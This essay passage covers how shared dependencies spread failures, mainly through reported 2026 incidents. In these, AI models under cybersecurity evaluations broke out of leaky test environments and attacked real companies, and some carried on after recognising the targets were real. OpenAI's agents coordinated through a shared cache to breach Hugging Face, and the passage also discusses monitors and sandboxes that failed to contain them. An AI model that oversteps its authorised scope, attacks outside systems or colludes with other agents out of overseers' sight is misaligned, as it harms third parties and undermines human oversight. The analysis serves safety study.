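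AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres kept apart so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. Careful customers spread their systems over several zones. Akamai argues that doing so gave no protection in October. It sells rival cloud services and so has an interest in saying this, but the argument is sound, because the zones are physically separate but the defect was in software that served all of them.

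Akamai also reports that people trying to restore service found their tools unreachable or showing old data. Their written plans for switching to backup systems relied on AWS functions that had stopped working. Londoners lost the water engine at the bridge in much the same way.

Slack and Snapchat failed from a common cause, the AWS outage, but inside AWS the failure spread from a database to other services. The database errors ended after about three hours. Fixing them did not restore the services that had failed because of the database, and most of the remaining time was spent on those services.

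For companies that run agents, the closest equivalent is an outage at a model provider. The retailer's three agents would all stop together, however well it had separated them, and so would the agents of every other customer without a second provider. Even a second provider may rent its computers from the same cloud company as the first. Stopping is usually safer than acting wrongly, but if the accounts agent stops after sending a payment and before recording it, it may pay again when it restarts.

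Public figures on such outages are hard to use. The *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) by IsDown, a company that tracks online services, collects the incidents that major AI providers announced in January 2026. It warns against treating a provider with more incidents as less reliable, because that provider may report more openly. Incident counts also don't show how many customers' agents stopped or what they left half-finished.

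### Four AI companies and one testing contractor

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a made-up company's computers inside a closed environment and find a hidden piece of information. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that several leading companies gave some of this work to one start-up, Irregular.

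In 2026 some of those environments turned out to have internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that this access was "unintentionally made available" and that some models then attacked real systems. Anthropic was the first to disclose its results, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Statements from OpenAI (2026) and Meta followed within a week, and Reuters reported Meta's in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its own incidents in September, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

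| Company | Real organisations its models entered | Made public in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three, and others in a fourth incident | 30 July, and September for the fourth | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | One, through its website | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta | One | 5 August | Reuters |
| Google | Three | 18 September | Sabin |

The four companies compete and have separate models, staff and networks, but their tests failed in the same way because they shared a contractor. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues caused Google's incidents and the others. In at least one exercise at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the made-up target had the same name as a real company or website.

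None of the four could have found this problem by inspecting only its own walls. Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated machines with no access to its internal systems or customer data, and it reports no damage to either. That separation protected Anthropic but not the outside organisations. A mistake about who was responsible for the outer boundary left it open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner, and a source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

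Anthropic has published the most detail. Its four incidents involved seven runs, each with a single copy of Claude that had no contact with the others. Four of the runs were repeats of one exercise, and in all four Claude attacked the same real company. Each time, Claude eventually recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason. Four runs is a small sample, but the result fits the experiments in which copies of one model made the same mistakes without communicating.

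A failure this rare is also hard to find by testing. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that tested an environment with 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no break-ins.

Where a wall is missing, the model's own restraint may limit the damage, but it is not reliable enough to serve as a wall. Google's model stopped once it realised that it had entered real companies. One of Anthropic's models did the same, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident, it usually carried on. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and it got into a real security company's database. In later simulations of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so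 about 30% of the time.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access and they treated what they found as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Closing the connection would solve the problem under the first explanation, but under the second, the same models might do harm through another gap. Anthropic still thinks that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been closed as intended, which is consistent with the models having been reckless.

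It then tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Some monitors did well, but one new type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly treated the environment as simulated, as the model had. A monitor that makes the same mistake as the model adds little protection, even if it runs on a separate system.

### Ten of 122 runs in a British test

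The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs, which implies that Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of its 43.

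No agent escaped from a sandbox. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off some safety filters to measure the models' full ability. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to get through this wall, so the incident provides almost no evidence about how strong it was.

The runs were supposed to be separate, but some became linked through a public website. One agent left messages there offering to work with others, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. Using different models did not prevent this link, because a credential works for any model that has it.

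Some runs were linked, so we should not treat the 10 as independent failures. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and within about an hour had stopped every run and isolated the machines. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. This is one of the few recorded cases in which such an environment contained harmful material from an agent. AISI found no resulting harm, but thinks that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, more because people were alert than because of any technical barrier.

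AISI also found mistakes in its own task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Agents sometimes overstepped in runs with correct instructions too, so the faulty instructions were only part of the cause.

### The service that joined OpenAI's agents

Tasks that seemed impossible played a larger part in a July 2026 incident, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which Reuters contrasts with the configuration errors that caused the Meta and Anthropic incidents.

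Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. Roughly 1,200 contacted each other through the shared package cache described earlier, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also got into parts of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

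The shared service let every agent reach every other, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 deployments. But even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, no more than about 6% took part. Some agents found the messages and declined to join. This is mildly encouraging about how easily agents recruit one another, but 700 agents were more than enough to cause the damage.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

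| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for others in the shared service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | Agents are in contact again |
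| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to the full investigation |

In early July, OpenAI's staff came close to stopping the failure without realising it, when they rebuilt the service and happened to erase the agents' messages. The managers in charge did not know how much contact there had been, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests. The agents still had the same kind of tasks and could use the same service, and by 8 July, just after the rebuild, they had resumed contact.

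The agents also had a common reason to look for help. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The unsolved tasks affected many compartments at once and made failures more likely to spread between them, as the drought of 1666 did with fire. The tasks may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI found that the agents responsible had mostly done an unusually large amount of reasoning, and an agent stuck on a hard task works for longer, which gives it more time to come across the messages. Most of the activity also came from one unreleased model, so the agents shared their training as well as being stuck on hard tasks.

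OpenAI has since made several repairs:

- It is building more isolated sandboxes and more controls on network access, so that one compromised service should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
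- It is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident. Another OpenAI test suggests that the software around a model matters a great deal. The model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when it ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, which were absent from the July tests.

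Better walls may not be enough for agents like these. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, helped investigate the incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents trying to get out will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox that failed, which supports Cotra's view. But the break-ins at Irregular's clients took no special skill at escaping, and closing the connection as intended would very probably have prevented them. Walls are therefore still worth repairing, even if the most capable agents will need other safeguards too.

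### What never reaches the public record

Large failures are much more likely than small ones to become public. AWS commits to publishing a summary when a problem has "broad and significant customer impact". A fault that stays inside one compartment would rarely qualify, so the faults that AWS's walls contained are mostly missing from its published summaries.

Companies also decide for themselves which incidents to disclose. Google learned of its three incidents in late July and felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them about seven weeks later, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

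Some failures stay hidden because nobody looks for them. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to report and might have appeared safer than Anthropic.

An investigation that looks thorough may still cover only part of what happened. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, although the first messages dated from May. The two groups had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra does not think that agent deceived them but cannot rule it out.

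These gaps matter most to anyone estimating how often walls work. Suppose the public record contains ten failures that got past a certain kind of wall. The wall fails half the time if it stopped ten others and once in a thousand times if it stopped 9,990, but the published reports would be the same either way.

The incidents of 2026 are also a poor sample of ordinary work. The companies and AISI had asked the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. An agent that answers emails about broken mixers is much less likely to attack a stranger's server, but it might still save a false refund policy where another agent will read it. That kind of mistake would probably never appear in a public report.

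Anthropic's second search comes closest to providing the missing total. It covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no reason to test a wall, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.
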